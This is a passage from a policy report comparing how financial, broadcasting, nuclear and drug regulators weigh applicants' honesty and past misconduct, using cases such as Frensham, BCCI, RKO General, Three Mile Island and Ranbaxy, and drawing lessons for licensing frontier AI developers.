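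The Upper Tribunal's *Saranac Partners Limited v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2024) concerned a wealth manager that wanted approval for its chief executive. The dispute was largely about how candidly he had answered interview questions roughly a decade earlier. Witnesses said he had behaved properly at Saranac, and the tribunal counted this in his favor. But according to Lewis Silkin's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA decision notice rejecting application for approval* (2024), it found that his dishonesty and lack of candor significantly outweighed his later good conduct. He had shown no remorse and still maintained he had been entirely open.

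This is hard to reconcile with the statistics on American financial advisers, whose risk of new misconduct fell steeply in the decade after a disclosure. The tribunal's approach makes more sense if continued denial is evidence that the cause of the misconduct is still there. But denial is evidence of that only if the earlier finding was right, since an innocent person would also deny the misconduct.

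### Frensham and the link between conduct and role

The Upper Tribunal's *Jon Frensham v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2021) helps show how far a regulator that can consider all the circumstances may go in treating bad behavior as evidence of unfitness. Frensham was a financial adviser and the only person approved to run his firm. In March 2017 a jury convicted him of attempting to meet a child following sexual grooming, and he received a suspended prison sentence. The FCA withdrew its approval of him and banned him from working in regulated finance, and he challenged the decision.

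The tribunal accepted that Frensham had acted without integrity, but held that a regulator needs more than a general lack of integrity. Conduct in private life must realistically bear on the standards of the regulated work. The tribunal drew this principle from cases about solicitors, including one in which the High Court had warned that "popular outcry is not proof" that something falls within a regulator's remit. The FCA therefore had to connect the conduct to its legal objectives by showing that Frensham posed a risk to consumers or to confidence in the financial system.

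FCA witnesses argued that someone willing to exploit a child might also exploit vulnerable clients. The tribunal called these claims "bare assertions". The FCA had offered no psychological or criminological evidence for them, and nothing suggested that Frensham had mistreated a client in the four years since his conviction. The FCA had also let him keep working during that time, which made it harder to argue that he was an urgent danger.

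The tribunal thought the public confidence argument was stronger, but it still wanted evidence. Many of Frensham's clients had left after learning of the conviction, but a significant majority had stayed, including some who knew about it. If the conviction had been the only ground, the tribunal would probably have asked the FCA to reconsider.

Frensham lost because of his conduct surrounding the offense. He had committed it while on bail, in deliberate breach of the conditions, which the tribunal took as evidence that he might put his own interests above his duties to a regulator. He had also failed to tell the FCA about his first arrest, his second arrest and imprisonment before trial, the loss of a professional certificate he needed for his work, and his professional body's decision to expel him. He had been unable to run the firm for several weeks while in prison, and nobody else was available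 to run it.

Frensham had an explanation for each omission. For example, he considered the first arrest a personal matter and thought the expulsion did not count while he was appealing it. The tribunal answered that the FCA, not he, was supposed to decide what was relevant. It gave him credit for four years of apparently compliant work, but little for rehabilitation, because he was still defending his failures to disclose.

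Applied to an AI developer, this reasoning would exclude a lot of conduct that attracts criticism, such as an unpopular political donation or a bitter commercial lawsuit, unless the supervisor could connect it to the duties of a license holder. Hiding a serious security breach from officials would count, because a licensed developer would have to report such breaches. The supervisor would also need evidence for the connection, and could not simply assume that a company willing to break one promise would release a dangerous model.

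The FCA has since adopted parts of this approach and resisted others. Under its new guidance, private conduct may show unfitness if it creates a material risk of a regulatory breach, but a "remote or speculative risk" is not enough. Lawful but controversial opinions on social media generally do not call a person's fitness into question. But the guidance allows the FCA to rely on serious misconduct without showing that it would cause "direct and discernible damage" to public confidence, which appears to be a response to the tribunal's demand for evidence. A tribunal does not have to follow the guidance, so the FCA may have to defend this position in a later case.

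### Refusing a firm for lack of candor

In 2006 the Upper Tribunal's predecessor explained why regulators put weight on candor. A firm called Eversure had applied for a license without disclosing a warning from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that it was inclined to reject the firm's membership application. The tribunal upheld the refusal of the license. It said the regulator's approval work was "entirely dependent on its being provided with full and accurate information". Small firms have little regular contact with supervisors, so the regulator has to be able to trust them to report problems themselves.

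The Upper Tribunal's *EAK Group Ltd v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025) applied that reasoning to a used-car dealer that wanted permission to arrange loans for its customers. Erik Dalipi told the FCA that he was the firm's sole director, but the public register showed three. He explained that one of the other two had left and that the second, a co-owner, would have little involvement. He had also omitted details of his earlier companies because he considered them irrelevant. None of this necessarily ruled out permission, and the FCA sent him a list of questions to answer within ten working days.

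Dalipi never answered them. He believed an FCA caseworker had bullied him in a phone call, and he demanded a recording. When the FCA replied that it had not recorded the call, he stopped cooperating and asked it to refuse the application so that he could go to the tribunal. The FCA refused it in June 2024.

The tribunal found Dalipi a candid and credible witness and accepted that something in the call had unsettled him, but it still upheld the refusal. The questions were meant to protect consumers, and a firm that would not answer reasonable questions before getting a license gave the FCA little reason to expect openness afterwards. If he objected to the call, he could have complained and still answered the questions.

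The tribunal rejected the FCA's finding that the firm's financial resources were in doubt, because the firm had shown that it would have the required £5,000 in capital. Dalipi's strong language and his misunderstanding of the capital rules did not by themselves make the firm unsuitable either. The FCA accepted that applicants may reasonably challenge its requests and its reading of the law. The same allowance would matter in AI, where a developer might have good technical reasons to dispute a test or a proposed rule. A supervisor should be able to penalize a developer for refusing to hand over test results, but not for arguing that the test is badly designed.

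The case also clarifies the burden of proof. The FCA must first show, on the balance of probabilities, why it cannot be sure that the applicant would meet the conditions, but it does not have to prove that the applicant would break them. The applicant must then give reasons for sending the decision back. The tribunal decides only whether the refusal was reasonably open to the FCA, and it cannot grant the license itself. Under these rules, a regulator that documents its doubts carefully will usually win.

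Licensed firms can lose their permission on similar grounds. In the Upper Tribunal's *Forster T/as Premier Research and Marketing v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2026), failing to file regulatory returns was enough to make a business unsuitable.

A more complicated example is the Upper Tribunal's *BriceAmery Capital Ltd v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2026). In November 2025 the FCA decided to cancel an investment firm's permission because it had not paid an award made by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customer complaints. The firm said the complainant was an impostor. Courts twice refused it permission to challenge the award, in February 2025 and on March 12, 2026. The day before the second refusal, FCA staff spoke to the complainant by video, and a screenshot from the call looked more like another man in the case than the customer he claimed to be. The FCA concluded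 there was a compelling case of identity fraud and dropped the action.

The firm had been telling the FCA that the complainant had never supplied identity documents, but he had emailed a copy of a passport and bank statements in 2024. According to Solicitors Journal's *Tribunal refuses £1.1m costs claim against FCA in BriceAmery Capital case*, the tribunal found that the director had concealed those documents from the regulator. The firm may well have been right about the fraud while misleading the FCA about the evidence. A supervisor that relies on another body's finding should be prepared to reopen it and judge separately how honestly the company behaved while contesting it.

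### The American approach to bank applications

In the United States, a company generally needs the Federal Reserve's approval to acquire control of a bank. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 requires the Federal Reserve Board to consider the "financial and managerial resources" of the companies involved. Managerial resources include the competence, experience and integrity of officers, directors and principal shareholders. Under the Board's Regulation Y, they also include those people's record of complying with the law and the applicant's record of keeping commitments it made to the Board in earlier applications.

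That last criterion is a useful model for AI licensing. It concerns specific promises made to the regulator, often to win approval, so both sides know what the company promised and the Board can check whether it delivered. Most AI safety commitments have been public statements that the companies wrote themselves. If a supervisor accepted written commitments as part of a first license, it would have a much firmer basis for judging the company at renewal.

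The Federal Reserve can also draw on the work of its examiners, who inspect banks regularly and give them confidential ratings, including one for management. In a 2014 supervisory letter, SR 14-2, the Federal Reserve explained that organizations with less-than-satisfactory ratings or unresolved enforcement actions would face significant barriers to approval. It generally expected them to fix their problems before expanding. It allowed exceptions, for instance where a deal would strengthen a weak organization without distracting managers from fixing existing problems. The agency can also restrict a bank that already has its license, as it did when it limited Wells Fargo's growth in 2018.

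Many applicants withdraw when staff tell them that approval is unlikely, so the Board rarely has to issue a formal denial. Withdrawing is quicker and less embarrassing for the bank, but the public seldom learns what the problem was, and few courts review the reasoning. The British system has produced a body of published decisions that future applicants can study, while the American one depends more on private conversations. The British practice of giving reasons looks safer for frontier AI, where a handful of companies would negotiate with officials under intense political pressure.

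### The international baseline

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, publishes the Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision, the main international standard. Under the principle on licensing criteria, an authority must be able to set criteria and reject applicants that do not meet them. At a minimum it should assess:

- the bank's ownership and governance, including the fitness and propriety of board members and senior managers
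- its strategy and operating plan
- its internal controls and risk management
- its expected finances

The detailed criteria cover the suitability of major shareholders, including the ultimate owners, and the source of the bank's initial capital. Directors and senior managers should have relevant skills and no criminal record or adverse regulatory judgment that makes them unfit. The authority should reject an application if the information is inadequate, and it should be able to revoke a license obtained with false information. It should also check that the proposed structure would not hinder effective supervision.

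These standards are broad and countries apply them differently, but they show that judging an applicant's record is a normal part of licensing banks. The emphasis on ownership is especially relevant to AI companies with unusual structures, such as a nonprofit that controls a commercial business, because a supervisor would need to know who can overrule the people making safety promises. The Basel Committee's concern with hidden ownership reflects experience with a bank that had deceived its regulators about ownership.

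### BCCI

The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. BCCI had its holding company in Luxembourg, a major subsidiary in the Cayman Islands and its working headquarters in London. No single authority supervised the whole group.

In the late 1970s a group of Middle Eastern investors, advised by BCCI, tried to buy Financial General Bankshares, a bank holding company based in Washington. American officials had reason to be suspicious, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued BCCI and several of the investors in 1978 over undisclosed purchases of the company's shares. The defendants had settled without admitting wrongdoing. At a Federal Reserve hearing in April 1981, the investors and their lawyers assured officials that BCCI was not paying for the takeover and would not control the bank. The Board approved the purchase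 that August, and the new owners later renamed the company First American.

The assurances were false. BCCI secretly controlled a large American banking group through many of the investors, whom it had financed and who held their shares on its behalf. A Senate inquiry led by John Kerry and Hank Brown concluded in 1992 that the Federal Reserve already had substantial circumstantial evidence of BCCI's role when it approved the deal. In the inquiry's view, the Federal Reserve would not have approved it without the specific assurances it received.

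By early 1985 the Central Intelligence Agency knew a good deal about BCCI's American ambitions and reported it to the Treasury and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, neither of which supervised First American's holding company. The Federal Reserve did supervise it, but according to the Senate inquiry, the CIA did not give the Federal Reserve the critical information.

Federal prosecutors charged BCCI with laundering drug money in 1988, and it pleaded guilty in January 1990. The Federal Reserve did not obtain detailed evidence of BCCI's loans against First American's shares until around the end of that year. It opened a formal investigation in January 1991, and regulators in several countries shut BCCI down that July. BCCI later pleaded guilty to racketeering in the United States. First American's chairman, Clark Clifford, and its president, Robert Altman, had been the investors'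 lawyers. They said that BCCI had deceived them too. A jury acquitted Altman in 1993, and Clifford never stood trial because of ill health.

Congress responded in December 1991 with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. Foreign banks now needed the Federal Reserve's approval to open American offices, and the Board had to consider whether a home authority supervised the whole group. The Board also had to reject a bank acquisition if the applicant would not give adequate assurances that it would supply the information needed to enforce the law. The Act also added the reference to integrity to the definition of managerial resources. In Europe, a 1995 directive required authorities to refuse firms whose close links with other companies would prevent effective supervision. The threshold condition on effective supervision that the Upper Tribunal applied to EAK Group still contains such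 a test.

These reforms changed what a regulator had to prove. In 1981 the Federal Reserve would have needed to show that the investors were lying. Under the later rules it could refuse an applicant whose structure, or unwillingness to supply information, made it impossible to find out whether it was lying. An AI licensing law could include the same ground. A supervisor could then refuse a license if it could not see a developer's internal test results or work out who controlled the company, without proving that anyone had concealed anything.

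### What an AI supervisor would lack

Financial regulators judge conduct against rules that firms knew about when they acted. In the solicitors' case that the Upper Tribunal followed in Frensham, the High Court held that a duty to act with integrity "must comprise identifiable standards", and it looked for those standards in the profession's own handbook. Frontier developers have no comparable handbook. Their safety frameworks differ, and companies can rewrite them. Until a law sets common duties, a supervisor would often have to decide what the standard should have been as well as whether the company met it.

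A frontier AI licensing authority would also lack a long record of inspections. A bank examiner can compare this year's findings with earlier ones and see whether managers fixed what they had agreed to fix. CAISI has worked with developers only under voluntary agreements, and mainly on their models.

Financial regulators can also draw on other people's judgments. The refusal of Ashraf Wealth Management rested on references from two previous firms, and Frensham's professional body told the FCA that it had not renewed his certificate. AI developers have no professional body that could expel them, and few outsiders see enough of their internal work to give a reference. Former employees can describe what happened, but they may have confidentiality duties or grievances.

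The application itself tests a developer's candor, so an AI supervisor would have some evidence from the start. EAK Group had no history with the FCA, and it refused to cooperate less than two months after applying. The supervisor could ask every developer the same questions about failed tests, security breaches and broken commitments, then compare the answers with documents and interviews. It should keep a full record of these exchanges. In EAK's case, the only evidence of the disputed call was the caseworker's notes and Dalipi's memory, and the tribunal could not determine what had gone wrong.

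## How broadcasting, nuclear and medicines regulators judge character

British law requires financial regulators to consider "all the circumstances" of an applicant but does not specify what kinds of misconduct should count. Three American regulators have had to be more specific. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses radio and television stations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and radioactive materials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. All three depend on information that companies collect about themselves, as a supervisor of frontier developers would.

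### The FCC's character policy

The Communications Act allows the FCC to ask applicants about their character but doesn't define the word. For many years the FCC had no written policy on character, and its decisions were sometimes inconsistent, as Judge Garland recounts in *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000). In 1986 it adopted a policy that focused on whether an applicant would deal truthfully with the agency and follow its rules.

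Under that policy, a breach of communications law or the FCC's own rules was always relevant. Misconduct in other fields counted only if it fell into a few categories linked to honesty or fair competition in broadcasting, and generally only after a court or another agency had ruled on it. In 1990 the FCC decided that this was too narrow and added all felony convictions, reasoning that someone willing to commit a felony might also be willing to break FCC rules. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Character evaluation of broadcast applicants*, still listed both policies in January 2025, along with changes from 1991 and 1992.

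| Type of misconduct | 1986 policy | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking communications law or FCC rules | Relevant | Relevant |
| Fraud on another government agency, crimes of dishonesty, broadcasting-related violations of competition law | Relevant after a ruling | Relevant after a ruling |
| Other felonies | Generally not relevant | Relevant after a conviction |
| Conduct that would "shock the conscience" | May be relevant even before a ruling | May be relevant even before a ruling |

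A company doesn't automatically lose its license for relevant misconduct. The FCC weighs eight factors: how willful, frequent, recent and serious the misconduct was, whether managers or owners took part, what the company did to correct it, how well it has otherwise followed FCC rules, and whether the offender has reformed. Mondaq's *ALJ Declines to Rubber Stamp EB Position on License Revocation* describes a case in which the FCC's enforcement staff argued that an owner's felony conviction made his company, Arm & Rage, unfit to hold a license. The FCC's judge agreed that the conduct was willful, but it was a single offense from long ago, and she found that the staff had not proved the company unfit.

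Contemporary Media, the company in the case Garland decided, fared much worse. Michael Rice owned and ran it and two other companies, with radio stations in Missouri and Indiana. Prosecutors charged him in 1991 with sexually abusing children, and a state court convicted him of twelve felonies in 1994. Between the charges and the conviction, his companies assured the FCC that he had no managerial role at the stations. The FCC found that he had been heavily involved in running them, and it revoked the licenses because of both the crimes and the false assurances.

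The companies argued that Rice's crimes had nothing to do with broadcasting. The court disagreed, because the FCC "relies heavily on the honesty and probity of its licensees" in a system where they largely police themselves. The court considered it reasonable to infer that a man willing to commit such crimes would also break rules requiring openness. In the Frensham case, the British tribunal refused to draw a similar inference without evidence. The British approach seems better, although the inference about Rice needed less support because his companies had misled the FCC. Their lawyers conceded that intentional misrepresentation would by itself have justified revoking the licenses.

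For frontier developers, the narrower 1986 standard is probably the better model. A company that has defrauded another agency has given the supervisor a reason to doubt what it reports about its models. A conviction for an environmental offense at a data center is a much weaker reason to doubt those reports, unless it is part of a wider pattern of breaking rules. A broad standard also leaves more room for political pressure, which is a current concern in broadcasting. Disney and ABC sued the FCC on free-speech grounds over an early review of ABC's licenses (Zimmermann, *Disney and ABC sue FCC on First Amendment grounds*, 2026), and a judge has since halted the review (Coats, *Gomez*, 2026).

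### RKO General

RKO General, a subsidiary of the tire manufacturer General Tire, owned television stations in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. In 1980 the FCC refused to renew any of the three licenses, citing several kinds of misconduct. In *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Mikva (1981) explained why only one kind was enough to justify denying renewal.

In December 1975 a rival applicant for the Boston license asked the FCC to reopen the case, alleging that General Tire had bribed officials, kept secret accounts and concealed all this from the FCC. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was already looking into the company's overseas operations. RKO nevertheless told the FCC in January 1976 that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation". The SEC opened a formal investigation in February, and General Tire told its shareholders that month about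 the SEC's preliminary findings. RKO didn't tell the FCC about them until May. In July 1977 General Tire admitted a long list of misconduct in a published report required by its settlement with the SEC.

RKO argued that its statements had been technically correct, but the court faulted it for what it had failed to say. An FCC rule required applicants to report, within thirty days, any substantial change that might affect the decision on their application. RKO therefore couldn't leave the other side to prove its case, as a defendant in a lawsuit may.

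The court also rejected the defense that nobody had shown the FCC was misled. It quoted a 1946 Supreme Court decision: "The fact of concealment may be more significant than the facts concealed." As the license holder, RKO was responsible for the information the FCC received, whether it had been protecting its parent, General Tire, or General Tire had withheld information from it. Legal advice to keep quiet was no excuse either. Under the same reasoning, an AI developer could not blame a misleading safety report on a parent company that had withheld the test results.

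The court rejected the FCC's other grounds. One was General Tire's habit in the early 1960s of favoring suppliers that bought advertising on RKO stations. The law on such deals was unclear then, and the FCC had earlier decided that much the same conduct did not disqualify RKO. The court held that the agency couldn't apply its new, stricter view to conduct that had stopped almost fifteen years before. An AI supervisor would be open to the same objection if it judged a 2023 safety promise by standards first stated in 2026.

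RKO had also filed inaccurate financial reports. The company admitted the errors but denied intending to deceive anyone, and the FCC had concluded otherwise without a hearing. The court held that only a hearing could settle what RKO had intended. It let the FCC count bribery and secret funds at General Tire, RKO's parent company, against RKO. But that misconduct could not justify disqualification by itself, because the FCC had not treated it as sufficient.

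The FCC had not formally charged RKO with lack of candor either. Ordinarily that omission would have invalidated the decision, but RKO's own filings and General Tire's later admissions left nothing to dispute. To prevent abuse, the court set conditions for acting without a formal charge in future cases. The misconduct must occur directly before the agency and be too blatant to deny, and the company must actually know what is at issue and have a chance to defend itself.

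The court upheld the refusal in Boston because RKO had been evasive in that proceeding. It sent the Los Angeles and New York cases back to the FCC because RKO deserved a chance to argue that those stations were different, and it let the FCC decide how much weight to give the Boston finding. Similarly, if a developer had misled a supervisor about one model, the supervisor would have to explain why the dishonesty affected the developer's permission to run others.

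Broadcast Law Blog notes that the FCC may forbid an unfit owner from selling its license, so that wrongdoers don't profit from a public asset. An AI developer refused a license would still own its model weights, and a supervisor would need to know who might buy them.

The RKO litigation began in 1965 and was still unfinished when the court ruled in 1981. A broadcasting regulator can tolerate that kind of delay because a television station changes slowly. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so an AI regulator would need a way to protect the public while a case about a developer's honesty was pending.

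### Character in nuclear licensing

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the nuclear regulator require whatever information it needs to judge an applicant's technical and financial qualifications and "the character of the applicant". It also lets the regulator revoke a license for a material false statement in the application. Congress didn't say what good character means, so regulators and courts have had to define it case by case.

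One of the clearest cases involved Hamlin Testing Laboratories, a small Michigan company that used radioactive sources to take X-ray-like images of industrial equipment. Its license named the people who could do this work. According to Judge Thornton (1966), in *Hamlin Testing Laboratories, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the company applied to renew the license in April 1963, and inspectors visited five days later. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated nuclear materials before the NRC, refused the renewal that June.

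The Commission's staff accused Hamlin of letting ten unauthorized people do or help with the work. The company's log recorded that Mr. Hamlin had used the source at a nuclear power plant, when unauthorized employees had used it. He had also led inspectors to believe that only authorized people had done the work at three sites. There were six further violations, including letting employees work without badges that measure radiation exposure and failing to keep records of radiation surveys.

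A hearing examiner agreed that Hamlin had broken the rules, but he thought the company had been trying in good faith to train new staff and that the false log entries were mistakes. He also thought Mr. Hamlin had lacked candor but had not knowingly reported false information. He recommended a conditional license, in this case a renewal for a limited term.

The Commission overruled the examiner. It found the violations willful and described Mr. Hamlin's answers to the inspectors as "careful equivocation intended to mislead". Given the pattern of violations and false reports, it doubted that the company would behave acceptably even under a conditional license. The court affirmed the refusal because substantial evidence supported it, although the same evidence might have supported the examiner's decision. The court added that it could imagine no field that required stricter adherence to the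 rules than radioactive materials.

Without relying on the word "character", the Commission found that Hamlin was not qualified to hold radioactive material, and it treated keeping honest records as part of being qualified. The same approach is useful for an AI developer because the supervisor can ask whether the company is able and willing to produce records that others can rely on, without judging its moral worth.

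The case also shows that a company can evade license conditions by falsifying its logs if those logs are the main evidence that it is meeting them. A supervisor offering a conditional license to a developer that had misreported its tests would need an independent check, such as an evaluator inside the company or direct access to the test results.

Hamlin also argued that it should have received a warning and a chance to comply, as federal law generally requires before an agency withdraws a license. The court held that refusing to renew a license is not the same as withdrawing one. An AI developer might therefore have less protection at renewal than during the license's term, unless Congress decided otherwise.

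### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the Unit 2 reactor at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Unit 1, the undamaged reactor next to it, was already shut for refueling, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered it to stay shut. In August 1979 the NRC began a proceeding to decide whether Unit 1 could restart. Doubts about the honesty of the company that ran the plant became mixed up with the technical questions.

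The worst of these concerned leak tests at Unit 2. Operators had to measure regularly how fast cooling water was escaping from the reactor system, and shut the reactor down if they couldn't bring a leak within the permitted limit. For months before the accident, they got passing results by manipulating some tests and discarding others. TMIA's *Three Mile Island Falsified Reactor Coolant Leak Rates*, an account by a local campaign group, reports that a federal grand jury found falsified data from October 1978 up to the day of the accident. In 1983, prosecutors brought eleven charges against Metropolitan Edison, the subsidiary of General Public Utilities (GPU) that had run the plant. The company pleaded guilty to one charge and no contest to six, accepting conviction on those six without admitting guilt.

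The leak tests closely resemble a developer's tests of its own models. A company could run a test for dangerous capabilities several times, report only the run with the best result, and describe the others as technical failures. Even if the reported figures were real, they would give the supervisor a false picture. To catch this, the supervisor would need to see every run, including those the company considered invalid.

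GPU's case for restarting Unit 1 rested largely on new management. It had set up a separate company, GPU Nuclear, to run its reactors, and in 1983 it proposed further changes to its management. In January 1984 the NRC's staff advised that restart would pose no undue risk, even though investigations of the company's integrity were still open. The staff made this conditional on GPU's changes and on the agency first completing its review of leak tests at Unit 1.

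That review was a sensible condition, because replacing the people responsible for Unit 2 would not have been enough if the same thing had happened at Unit 1. The NRC's staff looked at whether operators at Unit 1 had deliberately falsified tests, whether they had thrown out invalid results, whether they had a motive, and whether managers were involved. A supervisor could do much the same with a developer that had misreported one model's tests, checking whether a different team had also misreported another model's tests.

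The company's conduct after the accident also made it harder to believe that the problem had left with the old managers. Operators had cheated on licensing exams in 1981, and it emerged that the company had made material false statements to the NRC, including in its response to the agency's findings about the accident. A reorganization deserves little credit for curing misconduct that continues after it.

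The NRC's own investigation was slow. In August 1984, after the criminal case had ended, the head of its investigations office, Hayes, sent the commissioners *Alleged Falsification of Leak Rate Surveillance Test Data* (1984). It set out information the agency had accumulated since May 1979 rather than the results of a completed investigation. An AI supervisor that also waited for prosecutors would still have to decide whether it could trust the company now, because a criminal court decides only whether a company committed a particular offense.

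In February 1985 the NRC (1985) considered whether the falsification at Unit 2 required it to reopen the restart record or hold a separate hearing. It kept the matter out of the restart case, and a separate inquiry later examined what individual employees had done. In May the NRC set out its overall views on the company's competence and integrity and allowed the restart. Two management issues were still unresolved, the quality of operator training and the accuracy of a 1979 message in which GPU's president told a congressman how plant staff had understood the accident. The commissioners decided that neither was reason enough to keep the reactor shut, with one of the five dissenting. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, and Unit 1 restarted in October 1985, more than six years after the accident.

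The NRC's decision is defensible if the people who falsified the tests no longer had power over safety and the new organization had better controls. But separating the old misconduct from the restart made it easier for the agency to approve the restart before it had fully explained what went wrong. An AI regulator should at least insist on knowing who made the relevant decisions, since otherwise it couldn't tell whether a reorganization had removed those people.

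### The FDA's Application Integrity Policy

If a company has given the FDA false data, the agency stops evaluating the scientific claims in the affected applications until it can establish whether the data are reliable. This procedure applies the credibility reasoning discussed earlier, and it requires less than a judgment of the company's character.

The policy came out of a scandal in the generic drug industry. According to FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), investigators had found by July 1991 that four FDA employees had taken illegal gratuities from generic drug companies and that eleven companies had submitted falsified data. The policy therefore covers bribery as well as fraud and untrue statements of material facts.

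Responding to objections from companies and others, FDA said in *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) that it would use the process only when a pattern or practice of wrongful conduct raised a significant question about the reliability of the data. It didn't have to prove intent, because careless work can also make data unreliable. It also didn't have to wait for a conviction or for another agency to finish investigating. This threshold would suit AI well, since it is often easier to show that a developer's test results are wrong than that somebody lied about them.

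Once the FDA invokes the policy, it investigates how far the problem extends and carries out what it calls a validity assessment of the affected applications. It generally postpones their scientific review in the meantime. If doubts about the data remain, it will not approve the application. If it finds fraudulent data that make an application unreliable, it will ordinarily refuse the application, or begin withdrawing approval if the drug is already approved. To fix the problem, the company has to file a new application rather than send replacement data. The application has to identify the false parts of the old one, and the company's most senior responsible official has to certify that the new one is truthful.

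Some companies objected that an open-ended pause amounted to banning them, which the FDA had no express power to do at the time. The agency answered that a pause was not a sanction, since a company could still win approval later, and that it therefore didn't have to hold a hearing first. That may be legally right, but a pause can still do a company severe commercial harm. For an AI developer, a pause would be even closer to a ban, because a year's pause could outlast the period in which a model is worth releasing. A supervisor using this method should set itself deadlines and give the company a quick way to challenge the pause.

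The FDA also refused to limit the policy to applications in which it had already found false data. Investigators later found fraudulent submissions from every company that had given illegal gratuities to FDA employees. When they found fraud or discrepancies in one of a company's applications, they usually found more in others. This supports checking a company's other applications after finding misconduct in one, although the FDA already had reason to suspect these companies. The agency said it could still confine an assessment to a few applications if, for example, one person was wholly responsible and could have affected only those.

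FDA managers can keep reviewing an important new treatment while they check its data, and the agency gave AIDS drugs as an example. The policy therefore leaves managers some discretion, and one commenter complained that words such as "ordinarily" and "generally" weakened it. Similar discretion might be useful if an AI developer under suspicion had an urgent security fix to release.

To restore the FDA's confidence, a company ordinarily has to take four steps:

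1. It cooperates fully with investigations into the cause and extent of the misconduct.
2. It identifies everyone who was or may have been involved and removes them from authority over matters that the FDA regulates. It doesn't have to dismiss them.
3. It conducts a credible internal review, with outside consultants whose reports go to the FDA at the same time as to the company.
4. It commits in writing to a plan to prevent a recurrence, signed by its most senior responsible official.

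The FDA then inspects the company again and looks for positive evidence that its data are reliable. When one commenter pointed to a case in which a consultant had missed false statements, the agency replied that outside audits supplement its own investigation but do not replace it. Proposals to have private auditors assess AI developers raise the same concern, particularly where the developer pays the auditor.

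Another commenter noted that the policy gives a company that discovers its own fraud little reason to come forward if it thinks the FDA is unlikely to find it. The FDA agreed that this was important but left it to its wider policy on penalties, though it said that a company's cooperation would probably affect how easily the company could re-establish its credibility. An AI supervisor would do better to spell out what a developer gains by reporting its own bad data, because outsiders have little chance of finding it.

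### Ranbaxy

The best-known use of the policy concerned Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker. On February 25, 2009, the FDA (2009) announced that Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib had falsified data and test results in approved and pending applications. Perrone (2009) reported in *FDA Halts Review of Drugs from Ranbaxy Plant* that the false results concerned more than two dozen generic drugs, and Ghose reported in *Ranbaxy falsified drug data* that they included shelf-life data. Karst (2009), in *Ranbaxy's Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility*, called the FDA's use of the policy unusual.

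The FDA had already blocked imports from the plant in September 2008 because of manufacturing violations. According to Rediff, the agency said publicly in 2009 that it had no evidence that the drugs on sale failed its quality specifications and had identified no health risks from them. It still stopped reviewing the affected applications. Even if a drug was good, the agency would have had no reliable basis for approving it.

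The FDA limited its action to applications that relied on suspect data from Ranbaxy's plant in Paonta Sahib, India. According to OHS Online's *FDA Takes Regulatory Action against Ranbaxy India Plant* (2009), these included applications for certain drugs that Ranbaxy made in the United States.

FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* lists a January 2012 consent decree with Ranbaxy, a court order that the parties agreed to. In May 2013 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $500 million over false claims, manufacturing violations and false statements to the FDA. That September the agency wrote to the company about a violation of the decree and barred its Mohali plant from making drugs for the American market.

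The ban on manufacturing at Mohali suggests that Ranbaxy had problems beyond one plant, but it doesn't show that staff had also falsified data, so even with hindsight it isn't clear that the FDA should have paused all of the company's applications in 2009. Starting with the data known to be false, and widening the pause if the company can't show that the cause was local, seems fairer than assuming the worst about everything it has submitted. It may be harder to limit a pause in this way at a frontier developer. If one group tests every model that a company builds, a pause limited to that group's data would cover the whole company.

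## Gathering and proving the facts of a developer's record

A supervisor considering its first applications for frontier licenses would have no inspection history. It would have to assemble a file on each applicant's conduct, starting with the company's sworn statement and then checking it against sources the company doesn't control.

### The applicant's account and the public files

A named senior officer of each applicant should answer the supervisor's standard questions under oath. The questions would cover failed tests, security breaches, broken commitments, government inquiries, enforcement actions and lawsuits over a fixed period. An admission usually needs no further proof. The main weakness is that lawyers tend to read questions narrowly, and may leave out an informal inquiry when asked about "investigations". The supervisor should therefore define the terms in its questions, and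 the company should list the files and staff it consulted, so that the supervisor can later tell a deliberate omission from a careless one.

Court and enforcement records come next because the supervisor can get most of them without the applicant's help. A final judgment shows what a court decided, and exhibits and sworn testimony can show what managers knew at the time. A lawsuit's complaint proves only that somebody made an accusation. When an American judge declines to dismiss a case at an early stage, the judge has normally assumed for the sake of argument that the accusations are true, so nobody should cite the ruling as a finding that they are. Court files also omit private arbitration and sealed settlements. The supervisor can fill some of these gaps by asking the agency or the opposing party for the underlying documents.

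A company whose shares trade publicly in the United States must describe material legal proceedings and material cybersecurity incidents in its securities filings. Because false filings can bring liability, the filings are fairly good evidence of what management knew. But "material" means important to investors, so a company might never report a failed safety test that didn't threaten revenue. The dates of the disclosures are often the most useful part. General Tire told its shareholders about the SEC's preliminary findings three months before RKO told the FCC, and anyone who compared the two documents could see the delay.

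### Incident reports and the new official records

In 2025, legislators began to create official records specific to frontier AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, justify any material change to it within 30 days, and report publicly on the risks of each new frontier model. All frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

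New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours. New York's governor signed the final version of its law in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6 and went further by requiring annual outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Neither law has produced records yet.

| Law | Published or sent to legislators | Confidential |
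|---|---|---|
| California, in force | Safety frameworks and model reports; anonymized summaries of incidents and employee reports from 2027 | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, employee reports |
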